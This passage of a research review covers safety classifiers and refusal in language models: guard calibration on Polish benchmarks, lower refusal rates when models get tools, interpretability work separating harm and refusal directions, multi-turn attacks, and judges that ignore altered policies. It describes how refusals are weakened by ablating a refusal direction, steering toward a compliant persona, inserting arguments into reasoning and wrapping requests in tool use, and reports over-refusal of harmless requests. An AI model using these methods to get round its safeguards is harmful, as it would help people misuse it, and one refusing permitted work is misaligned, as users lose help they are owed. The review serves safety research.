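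Górski and colleagues conclude that the problem is mainly calibration, not discrimination. This conclusion fits the results for self-harm and sexual content better than those for crime, where the AUC was only 0.72. Crime is the label on 505 of the 520 prompts, and that AUC is uncertain because only 15 prompts fall outside the category.

The team then compared three training methods. One gave rare categories more weight in the training objective, and another averaged the model's representation over all tokens instead of using a single summary token. The table shows macro-F1, the average F1 score across the five categories.

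| Training recipe | Familiar data | Gadzi Język |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.911 | 0.699 |
| Extra weight on rare categories | 0.914 | 0.656 |
| Average over all tokens | 0.914 | 0.606 |

Averaging over tokens scored highest on familiar data by a tiny margin (0.9138 against 0.9136) and lowest on Gadzi Język. A developer who relied on the familiar data would have picked it. But the three recipes differ by less than 0.3 points on familiar data, and the 95% confidence interval for the standard recipe on Gadzi Język runs from 0.49 to 0.80. On four other Polish benchmarks, extra weight on rare categories helped on one, hurt on two and made almost no difference on the fourth. The paper gives no figures for averaging over tokens on those benchmarks, and it concludes that the separation between recipes "does not survive to independent data". The experiment is a good reason to test on new data before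 choosing a recipe, but weak evidence that better scores on familiar data generally come with worse scores on new data.

Changing the training examples had larger effects. The team had added synthetic prompts phrased as commands, like those in Gadzi Język, and leaving out all synthetic data lowered macro-F1 on Gadzi Język from 0.633 to 0.472. Adding typos and altered characters to the training texts raised macro-F1 only slightly, from 0.601 to 0.611 in an early comparison. The paper also reports that synthetic crime prompts raised F1 for crime from 0.675 to 0.985. A classifier that labelled every prompt in Gadzi Język as crime would also score 0.985, so this result doesn't show that the model learned to recognise crime better.

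Training data can also end up in a test by accident. Górski and colleagues found that 899 of the 900 items in another Polish benchmark, PL-Guard, were in their own training data. The model had an F1 of 0.997 for detecting unsafe text on that benchmark, and they excluded the result.

### One threshold on several kinds of harmless text

The Gadzi Język dataset has no safe texts, so the thresholds that maximised F1 on it made the Baszta model flag every safe text as crime. With thresholds refitted on a mixture of safe and harmful texts, the model flagged 5.5% of safe texts from the same mixture.

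With those thresholds unchanged, false alarms on four other benchmarks ranged from 10% to 86%:

| Benchmark | What counts as harmless | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| KLEJ CBD | Posts without cyberbullying | 10% |
| HateCheck-PL | Near-misses for hate, such as quoting hate to condemn it | 33% |
| PolyGuard-PL | Machine-translated prompts labelled harmless | 36% |
| BAN-PL | Social media posts that moderators left online | 86% |

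The last figure mostly reflects different definitions of harm. Many posts that the moderators allowed contain profanity, which Baszta's training data labels as vulgar. Sójka, a Polish guard trained on texts labelled by volunteers, flagged only 23% of the same posts and had a higher F1 score. A threshold that was reasonable for one group of harmless texts was therefore useless for another.

### Systems that disagree about the same text

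If training data and policies shape the boundary between harmful and harmless, systems from different developers should rate identical texts differently. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, tested this on hate speech with more than 1.3 million synthetic sentences about 125 groups of people. They compared seven systems: the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, Google's Perspective API, and four general models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. Ratings of the same sentences differed markedly between systems, and the gaps were larger for some groups than for others. Fasching and Lelkes attribute these gaps to systematic differences in where each system's boundary lies.

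The systems also differ in their underlying models and in how they produce a rating, so the comparison can't isolate how much of the disagreement comes from training examples. Still, it shows that the choice of system can determine whether a platform removes a post.

No system in Górski and colleagues' comparison was best on every test. HerBERT-PL-Guard, which has the same size and underlying model as Baszta, had a higher F1 on PolyGuard-PL (0.816 against 0.562) but a lower one on cyberbullying (0.459 against 0.669). HerBERT-PL-Guard had an advantage on PolyGuard-PL because it was trained on a similar labelling scheme.

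The smallest Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 0.766 on PolyGuard-PL but 0.263 on the social media posts in BAN-PL. It labelled nearly half of those posts "controversial", which the team counted as safe. Counting that label as unsafe raised F1 to 0.623, but it also raised the false alarm rate from 8% to 47%.

### The same intent carried out with tools

The form of an interaction with a chat model can change while the user's aim stays the same. A model may decline to write a threatening message in conversation, but an agent with access to email might send one. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on harmful requests from the AgentHarm benchmark, keeping each request unchanged while varying the instructions and the available tools.

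The table shows the percentage of requests refused. In the middle condition, the model was shown the relevant tools but told to answer in ordinary prose.

| Model | Conversation | Tools visible | Told to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1 | 39.5 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8 | 73.0 | 29.5 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5 | 53.5 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.1 | 74.4 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2 | 64.2 | 60.7 |
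| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5 | 79.1 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5 | 85.0 | 78.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 82.6 | 79.4 |

Every model refused less often with tools than in conversation, by 16 to 84 percentage points. Refusal rates in conversation predicted the size of the drop poorly. The two Qwen models refused about 97% of requests in conversation, but with tools the smaller one refused 54% and the larger one 30%.

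A system prompt that only described the model as an agent had little consistent effect. Making the tools visible accounted for 35% to 88% of the total drop, even though the model had been told to answer in prose. The system prompt also told it to produce tool calls, so some of the effect could come from the conflicting instructions. After Rodríguez and colleagues removed the conflicting instruction, visible tools still accounted for 23% to 62% of the drop.

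### Harm recognised but not refused

One possible explanation is that the models no longer recognise a harmful request when it involves tools. To test this, Rodríguez and colleagues subtracted a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones. This gives a direction in the model's activations, and they used a request's position along it as a measure of harm. They calculated one direction from conversations and another from tool use.

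The direction found in conversations still separated harmful from harmless requests in tool use, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.91 depending on the model, compared with 0.81 to 0.95 in conversations. The models therefore still contained most of the information needed to recognise harm.

But they represented that information somewhat differently. The cosine similarity between the two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.22 to 0.71. For comparison, two directions calculated from different halves of the data in the same setting had a similarity of at least 0.94.

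For each setting, the team also selected neurons that contributed more to the harm reading there than in the other setting. They then replaced these neurons' activity with its average on harmless requests. In all seven models outside the gpt-oss family, the reading in each setting fell more when they replaced that setting's neurons than when they replaced the other setting's. A similar test on attention heads, the components that collect information from other tokens, gave no consistent result.

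The largest difference was in how often the models refused at a given harm reading. Among the third of requests with the lowest readings, refusal rates were 43 to 98 points lower with tools than in conversation. The gap was smaller among requests with the highest readings. Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that tool use raises the threshold for refusing, but that the model still detects the harm. Shire and Kim found the same pattern in some frozen probes, but here the threshold is the chat model's own.

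The conclusion assumes that equal readings mean equal perceived harm in both settings. That assumption is uncertain because tool use also shifted the activations along many directions unrelated to harm. The published refusal rates cover only harmful requests, so they can't show whether refusals of harmless requests also fell.

The team also measured compliance differently in the two settings. In conversation, a guard model judged the reply, and with tools, the team looked for calls to the relevant functions. A model that tried to help but made the wrong call could therefore count as refusing, which would make the true drop larger than the reported one. A smaller test on requests to disclose private information showed a similar pattern.

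The experiment doesn't establish what causes the difference. Safety training with too few examples of tool use could produce it, but so could later training that rewards a model for completing tasks with tools. Comparing saved versions of one model from before and after each stage, as Dai and Patel did for demonstrations, would help separate these explanations.

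## What changes inside the model when its decision changes?

Suppose a chat model refuses the drain-cleaner question when it is asked alone but answers it after a long conversation. The conversation may have lowered the model's internal estimate of how harmful the question is, or it may have left the estimate unchanged and weakened the link between that estimate and refusal. Rodríguez and colleagues found signs of a weaker link when they gave models tools.

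If the model's estimate has got worse, the model needs more or better safety data. If only the model's use of the estimate has changed, developers have to repair the step from the estimate to the decision. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded requests, points out that refusal rates can't distinguish these two changes. The team used a probe to try to find out which had happened, but withdrew the result because the probe wasn't reliable enough.

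### A direction depends on the prompts behind it

Like Rodríguez and colleagues, researchers usually look for an internal estimate as a direction in the model's activations. At one layer and one token, they subtract the average for one set of prompts from the average for another:

r = mean(h in set A) − mean(h in set B)

Here h is the list of activations for one prompt. To measure a new prompt along the direction r, researchers multiply each of its activations by the matching number in r and add up the results. They can also change the activations while the model runs, either by adding a multiple of r (steering) or by removing the part that lies along r (ablation). If either change alters the model's refusals, the direction affects them rather than merely correlating with them.

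*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) made this method popular. Removing one direction from chat models' activations made them answer many harmful requests they had refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. But this doesn't show what the direction represents, because that depends on the two sets of prompts used to find it.

Suppose the activations contain three features, each either 0 or 1, for alarming wording, harmful content and an upcoming refusal. If set A contains harmful requests in alarming words that the model refuses, and set B contains ordinary harmless requests that it answers, the direction is (1, 1, 1). The question "How do I kill weeds?" then gets a reading of 1 from its wording alone, even if the model answers it. If the wording is equally alarming in both sets, the direction becomes (0, 1, 1), which still mixes harm with refusal.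 To separate those two, researchers need requests that the model handles wrongly. Comparing harmful requests that it refuses with harmful requests that it answers gives (0, 0, 1).

Real models show the same dependence. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) took 32 prompts used to build a safety-related refusal direction in Gemma 2 9B and rewrote them to invite other kinds of refusal on the same topics. One rewrite asked for things the model couldn't do. Steering with the direction built from it raised the number of refusals that cited a lack of ability from 6 to 26 out of 50 harmful requests. Two other rewrites didn't increase the kind of refusal they were meant to produce.

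A direction built from harmful requests can also fail to detect over-refusal. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), such a direction cleanly separated refused harmful requests from answered harmless ones, and ablating it lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests from 68% to 20%. But along this direction, harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused were mixed in with those it had answered.

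### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used a model's mistakes to distinguish harmfulness from refusal. They gave Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B single requests and read the activations at the last token of the request and at the last of the fixed markers that the chat format adds between the request and the reply.

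At each place, the researchers averaged the activations of refused harmful requests and of answered harmless ones, then checked which average the model's mistakes resembled. At the last token of the request, harmful requests the model had answered were mostly closer to the other harmful requests, and harmless requests it had refused were closer to the other harmless ones. At the last marker, requests instead grouped by whether the model refused them.

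Steering showed that both directions affect refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. The two directions were only weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2.

Since both directions can cause refusal, Zhao and colleagues designed a test in which the two directions should have opposite effects. They added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering harmless requests along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

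The first result is stronger evidence because steering made "Certainly" more likely, whereas a direction that only produced refusals should have made it less likely. The second is harder to interpret because "No" is both the correct answer about a harmless request and a word typical of refusals. The model may have kept its judgement, or the steering may have made negative words more likely.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) repeated the test on newer models, with mixed results. Steering along a harm direction changed 33% of the answers from Qwen2.5 14B. It first seemed to change 23% of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B, but it changed none in a stricter test that used random directions as a control.

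Zhao and colleagues conclude that a model's internal judgement of harm can be right even when its refusal decision is wrong. Their classifier, built from the harmfulness readings, supports this for over-refusal, as it correctly labelled 79% to 100% of the harmless requests that each model had refused. For harmful requests that the models had answered, it was right 94% of the time in Llama 2 but only 59% in Llama 3 and 55% in Qwen2. The classifier's fixed threshold of zero may explain some of these errors, but the models may also not have represented these requests as harmful.

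The separation was clearer with fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues used up to 400 examples to train the models to accept harmful requests, but the average harmfulness reading of such requests hardly changed. This fits the proposal in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that fine-tuning disrupts the route from recognising harm to refusing.

Features other than harm can also affect refusal. In *Mood Matters* (2026), strengthening one internal feature linked to sentence form produced refusals for every grammatical version of the test prompts, compared with about 18% under control steering. Suppressing the effect of sentence form led to harmful compliance in only 8% of cases, so harmful meaning could still sustain a refusal. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that its probe for harm did not misclassify harmless prompts containing frightening words. Words can therefore trigger a refusal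 without first raising the model's estimate of harm.

### How much of the model's knowledge refusal uses

A model that can distinguish right from wrong in a story has moral information that it could also use when deciding whether to refuse a request. Reblitz-Richardson tested whether models use this information in refusals or rely only on a narrower harm signal. The tests included matched pairs of requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's funds and one for help managing them honestly.

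The main experiment used OLMo-3-7B. Reblitz-Richardson copied activations from one request in a pair to the other and measured the effect on two internal readings, one for refusal and one for moral judgement. Reblitz-Richardson then copied only the part of the activations that lay along 1, 3, 8 or 16 moral directions, and calculated what share of the full effect remained.

The moral directions reproduced a growing share of the effect on moral judgement, rising from 5% to 46%, 59% and 66% as more directions were included. For refusal, the share rose from 3% to 27%, then settled at 22% to 24%. A single harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal, so the additional moral directions added nothing. About three quarters of the effect on refusal came from outside all 16 moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson calls this harm-keyed routing, meaning that refusal depends on a narrow harm signal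 rather than on broader moral information.

Other model families gave different results. The table shows the share of the full effect that each partial copy reproduced.

| Model | Moral directions, effect on judgement | Moral directions, effect on refusal | Harm direction alone, effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 66% | 24% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | about 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79% | 85% | 59% |

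In Llama, moral directions affected refusal about as much as they affected judgement, so its refusals seem to use broad moral information. The Qwen result came from only 19 pairs and was too uncertain to place that model in either group. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was not included in this test. Its refusal direction was more similar to the harm direction than to the other moral directions (cosine similarity 0.49 against 0.13), but this evidence is only correlational.

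The OLMo result also has limits. It rests on 42 pairs, and a confidence interval for the difference between judgement and refusal included zero. OLMo also rarely refuses requests of this kind. When tested on five similarly worded requests, from planning a monthly budget to laundering money, it refused only about 17% of the time at the most harmful level. The experiment therefore explains an internal refusal reading better than actual refusals.

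If the routing is as narrow as it appears in OLMo, surrounding examples that altered only the harm signal could change whether the model refuses a request without changing its moral judgement of that request. The same alteration should matter less in Llama. Both predictions are untested because Reblitz-Richardson did not vary the surrounding examples.

### Reasoning before the answer

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. This could make refusals less sensitive to context, because the model can revise its initial decision as it reasons. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2026) tested when during the reasoning the model decides whether to refuse.

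Researchers gave four open models 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts. For each prompt, a model wrote five separate passages of reasoning, then five answers following each passage. An automated judge scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). In all four models, scores varied less among answers that followed the same reasoning than among all answers to the same prompt. The reasoning therefore influenced the decision. In GPT-OSS-20B, it almost completely determined the decision, since scores for answers that followed the same reasoning had an average standard deviation of only 0.003.

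To find where the model makes its decision, Yamaguchi and colleagues cut passages off after each sentence and let the model continue from each cut ten times. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the outcome was often settled after the first sentence. This model is distilled, meaning its developers trained it to imitate the written output of the larger DeepSeek-R1.

Small differences in that first sentence could reverse the decision. For one harmful request, two openings with similar meanings led to average compliance scores of 0.00 and 0.98 over 15 continuations. The same openings led to scores of 0.13 and 1.00 in another model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so both models may have learned the association from DeepSeek-R1.

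In GPT-OSS-20B the outcome became fixed more gradually. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may teach a model the form of deliberation without its full function. But GPT-OSS-20B is also larger and received explicit safety training, which could also explain the difference. The comparison used 32 prompts per model, chosen because the outcome depended strongly on which reasoning the model happened to write, so it doesn't measure how often a first sentence settles the decision on ordinary requests.

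A gradual decision can still be unstable. Reblitz-Richardson inserted text arguing for one verdict or the other into GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning. The model refused in all seven cases where the text presented a harmless request as harmful. It complied in six of ten cases where the text presented a harmful request as harmless, and in five of ten when the test was repeated. The internal refusal reading also moved, but readings along about one in five random directions moved as far, so only the change in behaviour counts as evidence.

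These results give little reason to hope that deliberation alone will remove sensitivity to context. A retrieved document or an earlier answer could influence the first sentence of the reasoning, and in some models that sentence could determine the rest. Later reasoning could correct a bad start, but it could also reverse a correct refusal. When She and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort, harmless passages still flipped nearly as many verdicts on requests as before. All these models are open, and neither Yamaguchi and colleagues nor Reblitz-Richardson changed the text around the request, so the size of the problem in frontier models is unknown.

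Internal evidence is also harder to obtain from reasoning models. Ablating a refusal direction worked less reliably in the four reasoning models than in earlier chat models, and it typically reduced the reasoning models' scores on ordinary reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. A single direction may therefore describe refusal less well in models that reason.

### Experiments that change the surroundings

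The experiments on single requests show that a model can register harm and still comply, but they don't show that this happens when the surrounding text changes a decision. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) comes closest to testing this. Husieva and Alvarez compared conversations produced by three automated methods, each pursuing a harmful goal over several turns, with harmless dialogues on matched topics. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

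As the conversations went on, the harmful and harmless ones became easier to separate in the model's activations. They were easiest to separate when the model received the whole conversation, and generally harder when it received only the latest message. The harm directions were only weakly aligned with a direction that separated successful attacks from failed ones, which served as a stand-in for refusal. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that these attacks don't work by suppressing the model's internal representation of harm.

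The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it for a fixed request, because the messages changed from turn to turn. The later ones may have been more openly harmful. Attacks and harmless dialogues may also differ more in style as they get longer, which would make them easier to separate regardless of harm. In a control, harmful goals followed harmless filler turns, and the resulting directions were less consistent across layers than those from real attacks. The paper is also unclear about where it found the harm signal. Its methods section describes the last token of the message, but its abstract refers to the end-of-turn marker, where Zhao and colleagues found mainly a refusal signal.

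Husieva and Alvarez describe an earlier study by Bullwinkel and colleagues (2025) that seems to show the opposite. In Llama 3 8B, the activations for the model's own response became more like those of harmless responses as the conversation continued. That study covered five hand-written attacks and measured activations for the response, not the request. Both findings can be true if a model represents a request as harmful but its own answer as ordinary text.

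*ALTSTEER* (2026) kept each request fixed and changed what came before it. A gate that detects activations associated with refusal responded to 93.0% of harmful requests when they appeared alone, and to 89.5% when they followed a harmless question on the same topic and the model's answer. One harmless exchange slightly weakened the refusal signal. The gate doesn't separately measure how harmful the model judges a request to be, so the drop could come from a change in that judgement or in how the model uses it to decide whether to refuse.

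The required answer format can have a similar effect. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compared open and multiple-choice versions of questions about hazardous knowledge. In Llama 3.1 8B, the refusal direction was more active for open questions that the model refused than for multiple-choice ones. The difference was close to zero in Qwen3 8B.

*Question, Then Affirm* (2026) intervened on a model's activations in 13 cases where the model refused a prompt containing a claim but did not refuse a version that questioned the claim and then reaffirmed it. The activations differed between the two versions, although both ended by endorsing the same claim. When the researchers restored the missing difference in the second version, the model refused in 12 of the 13 cases. The added text had evidently changed something inside the model that affected refusal. But the restored difference may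 contain a harm estimate, a refusal signal or both, and the researchers had selected cases with this mismatch between versions.

To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to measure the model's internal signals for harm and refusal on the same requests, with and without the surrounding examples, then swap each signal between the two conditions. If restoring only the harm signal brought the refusal back, the examples had changed the model's estimate of harm, whereas if restoring only the refusal signal did so, they had changed a later step. The experiment would also need to include harmless requests, because a signal that triggers refusal for every request may have nothing to do with harm.

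Examples may also change the model's decision by shifting its persona, the kind of assistant it acts as. Dai and Patel cite research in which examples in the prompt had this effect, which fits the account that earlier answers serve as evidence about the assistant. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) found that steering Llama 3.1 8B towards a compliant persona reduced refusals of 313 harmful requests from 97% to 2%. However, more than half of the resulting outputs were incoherent or only partly harmful, so most of the lost refusals did not become full compliance.

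Removing the persona direction at layer 20 restored refusals to 97%, while removing a random direction did not restore them. Zhong and Li infer that persona controls whether a refusal the model has already computed appears in its answer. But they had also added the persona at layer 20, so removing it there largely cancels the addition. Removing it two layers later restored refusals to 86%, which is better evidence that the persona component itself suppressed them. Still, the researchers added that component artificially, and a real conversation may not shift the persona as strongly or in the same direction.

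## When should context change the verdict, and does it?

Suppose the parent adds to the drain-cleaner question, "He's two, and the bottle was open when I found him." Most people would want a chat model to take that sentence into account, but to ignore an encyclopaedia article that a search tool happened to add. So whether a shift in the verdict is an error depends on what context is supposed to contribute, and there are at least three views about that.

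### Three views of what should count

On the first view, two people who type the same request should get the same verdict, whatever anyone asked before them and however well they can explain themselves. Users can then predict what a system will help with, auditors can check a decision by repeating the request, and attackers gain nothing by changing the text around it. Weng and colleagues hold LLM judges to a related standard, under which a verdict may depend only on what an AI agent did and on the content of the safety policy, so rewording the policy without changing its meaning should not change the verdict.

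Others regard the surrounding text as evidence of intent. A system that considers only the words of the drain-cleaner question will either refuse the parent or help the poisoner. A pharmacist who hears an alarming question considers what the customer has already said, and few people would call that inconsistent. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in conversations about mental health, criticises technical work on refusal for often putting formal compliance with a policy ahead of what a message means in context.

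The third view is that an operator's stated policy should override what the model has learned to regard as harmful. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels*, give the example of a player who tells another, "you are awful at this". A gaming platform may count that as toxic because it disrupts play, but it isn't hate speech, because it doesn't target a protected group. *LPG* (2026) adds a practical reason: developers can't list every operator's rules before training, and the rules change faster than anyone can retrain a model. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guard model that follows this view strictly. It must enforce any rule the operator adds, and it may label a risk safe if no active rule covers it. The objection is that if an operator forgets to include a rule about poison, for example, the guard will let requests about it through.

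### The same request at two base rates

Bayes' rule shows how much the second view can change a verdict:

odds of bad intent after the request = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a person with bad intent is to send the request than anyone else is. Suppose it is 4. If 1% of users have bad intent, the odds that the sender does rise from 1:99 to 4:99, or about 4%. If 20% of users have bad intent, the odds rise from 1:4 to 4:4, or 50%.

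Whether the system should refuse at a given probability depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a missed harm is nine times as bad as a needless refusal, refusing is the better choice whenever the probability exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The system should then answer the request in the first setting and refuse it in the second. But half of the people it refuses in the second setting meant no harm, and it refuses them because of who else uses the service. The fairness argument for a fixed verdict is most convincing in this case.

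Base rates can differ this much even on one platform. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) reviewed posts from the social network Bluesky by hand. They judged 2.7% of 1,000 random posts unsafe, compared with 34.6% of 1,000 previously unlabelled posts that closely resembled ones Bluesky had already moderated. If a phrase is four times as common in unsafe posts as in safe ones, a post containing it has a 10% chance of being unsafe in the first group and 68% in the second. The 68% figure is too high if posts were chosen for the second group partly because they contained the phrase, since the calculation then counts the same evidence twice.

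### Which surroundings are evidence about this user

The surrounding text also has a likelihood ratio, and for a user's own earlier messages it can be far from 1. Suppose the person who asked about drain cleaner had just asked how to hide a bitter taste in juice, and that this question is 20 times as common among poisoners as among other askers. The probability of bad intent then rises from 4% to about 45%. It would rise further if parents didn't also ask that question when a child won't take medicine.

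Other people's requests in a batch are weak evidence of this user's intent. They give some indication of how common harmful requests are in the stream, but an operator can usually estimate that from far more data than one batch. An encyclopaedia passage has a ratio of 1 if the search tool would have found it for anyone who typed the same question, so it isn't evidence about the user. The tools connected to a model aren't either, because the operator chooses them. They might justify more caution, since an agent with tools can do harm directly. But Rodríguez and colleagues found that much of the change in refusal under tool use was already present when a tool was merely visible.

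The surroundings of a request can change the probability of bad intent. The operator's policy doesn't, but it can change what counts as harm and how serious each error is. Anything that changes none of these should not change the verdict. The views are therefore partly compatible, but they still conflict when a user states a purpose that nobody can check and when a policy contradicts what a model learned in training.

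### Judges that keep their own definition

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested whether LLM judges follow a policy that departs from their training. They used 13 models, ten general and three built for safety work. The main dataset had 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, which human annotators had labelled by topic and severity. The standard policy classed neutral information about a sensitive topic as safe. One altered policy classed every mention of self-harm as safe and every mention of sex as unsafe. The other was stricter and classed a mention of any of five sensitive topics as unsafe, including a request for resources on self-harm.

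By the human labels, the altered policies should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed about 5% on average. The judges were also about as accurate with no definition as with the standard one. This suggests they were applying criteria learned in training, which happened to agree with the written policy.

Most of the judges did very well at applying an unfamiliar rule unrelated to safety, which counted content as unsafe only if it mentioned a ball sport. But the Claude models and Cohere's Tiny Aya misjudged 15% to 45% of the harmful requests that this rule counted as safe. A developer might want that failure, because it stops an operator from switching off a model's safety judgement with a strange policy.

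Alloula and colleagues then removed the word "safety" from the instructions and replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2", without changing the content of the policies. The judges now changed more than twice as many verdicts when the policy changed, so they had evidently understood the altered definitions.

But more changes didn't always mean better verdicts. The table gives balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two classes) on the main dataset. Guessing would score 50%.

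| Altered policy | Material judged | "Safe" and "unsafe" | "1" and "2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm safe, sex unsafe | Requests | 57.5% | 68.1% |
| Self-harm safe, sex unsafe | Requests with responses | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Any mention unsafe | Requests | 54.1% | 55.9% |
| Any mention unsafe | Requests with responses | 68.4% | 49.4% |

Neutral labels made results much better in the first row and much worse in the last. On two other datasets, they improved accuracy in five of six comparisons, mostly by a few points.

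Some verdicts may also have stayed the same because the judge already flagged neutral questions about self-harm under the standard policy, so it had nothing to change under the stricter one. The judges' balanced accuracy under the standard policy was only 67%, so they must have made many errors of some kind before the policy changed.

These results seem to contradict those of Weng and colleagues, whose judges readily changed their verdicts when a strict policy became lenient. But Weng and colleagues oversampled cases that people label differently under strict and lenient standards. Such cases made up half of the sample from their main benchmark, compared with about 10% of the full benchmark. Their two policies also covered the same risks. A judge may be able to become more or less strict about familiar harms but unable to treat one as harmless. That wouldn't explain why judges responded weakly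 to Alloula and colleagues' stricter policy, which covered only familiar topics.

### Definitions that move the threshold but leave the errors

In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026), nine models labelled 1,000 texts from each of five datasets. The datasets cover social media, games, news comments and forums, and each has its own definition of toxic, hateful or offensive text. The models first received only the name of the category, then the dataset's definition, examples or both.

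The correct definition raised average accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%, and the AUC hardly changed (0.868 without the definition and 0.864 with it). Definitions borrowed from other datasets had a clearer effect on how much the models flagged. Narrow definitions of hate speech led them to flag too few texts, by 7 to 12 percentage points, and broad definitions led them to flag too many, by 9 to 13. The models therefore responded to the definition mainly by moving their threshold, and barely improved at telling which texts belonged in the category.

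Models had trouble correcting errors they made when given only the category name. Later prompts fixed 34.8% of these errors overall, but the rate fell from about 52% when the model had reported 60% to 70% confidence to about 21% when it had reported more than 90%. The published counts come to about eight prompts per error, so these averages seem to include prompts with a wrong definition. A separate test avoided this problem by giving the models examples, then the correct definition, then a request to reconsider, over three turns. They corrected only 18.7% of their errors.

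Casanova and colleagues point out that some of this resistance may be deliberate, since developers may not want a prompt to override safety training. The dataset labels could also explain some of it. One borrowed definition gave slightly higher accuracy than the correct ones (82.6% versus 82.0%), so the human labels may not exactly match the datasets' stated definitions.

General models have made better use of a detailed policy in another setting. Majumdar and colleagues gave models that read both text and images either short descriptions of Bluesky's categories or the full policy, with its reasons, detailed rules and exceptions. The full policy roughly halved the share of random posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. With it, Google's Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.60, versus 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system. These scores depend on only 27 unsafe posts, of which Gemini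 found 18.

The operator can also convey its standard through examples, which are a legitimate reason for a verdict to change because they indicate where the operator draws the line. When Majumdar and colleagues gave Gemini 3.5 earlier moderation decisions instead of the written policy, its best F1 was 0.59, at about three times the cost.

Models built for safety adapted less well. Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts, compared with 0.44 for the general model it is based on, and the full policy did not close the gap. *AdaGuard* (2026) notes that one version of Qwen3Guard accepts a policy as context but keeps its fixed list of harms. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) reports a similar problem in image guards, which often recognise risky content but don't reliably follow a changed policy.

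### When the user explains a harmless purpose

In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) tested whether chat models become more helpful once a user explains a harmless purpose. They paired each of 398 requests that look harmful with a harmless reason for asking. In one, a user asks how to imitate a celebrity's account and later explains that it's for a course on social media marketing. For each request, the researchers listed about 18 pieces of information that would serve the harmless purpose, leaving out any that could help someone do harm. They then measured what share of the list each of 14 models supplied.

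The table shows five of the models. The last column gives the share of conversations in which an LLM judge found at least one harmful reply.

| Model | First reply | Purpose stated at the start | Purpose explained later | Follow-ups without an explanation | Harmful: first reply → whole conversation with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 45.9% | 49.9% | 28.5% | 7.9% → 12.2% |
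| GPT-5.4 | 31.4% | 63.2% | 65.4% | 42.8% | 4.3% → 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 52.1% | 57.4% | 31.4% | 18.1% → 51.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.5% | 25.2% | 52.5% | 15.3% | 5.6% → 28.9% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6% | 70.7% | 75.2% | 49.6% | 9.4% → 65.0% |

All 14 models supplied more of the useful information after the user explained the purpose of the request. Longer conversations gave them more chances to do so, but follow-ups without an explanation helped much less, so the models did respond to the stated purpose. Explaining the purpose worked slightly better than asking again with the purpose included, and it added less harmful content. Objecting to the refusal without giving new information didn't help.

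The rise in harmful replies is harder to attribute to the explanations. The first figure in the last column covers one reply, while the second covers about four on average. If every reply from Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same independent 18.1% chance of being harmful, 55% of four-reply conversations would contain at least one harmful reply, more than the reported 51.6%. For Qwen3-Next-80B, the same calculation gives only 33%, which is below the reported figure, so its later replies were probably more likely to be harmful than its first. Follow-ups without an explanation also raised harm scores in every model, though by less.

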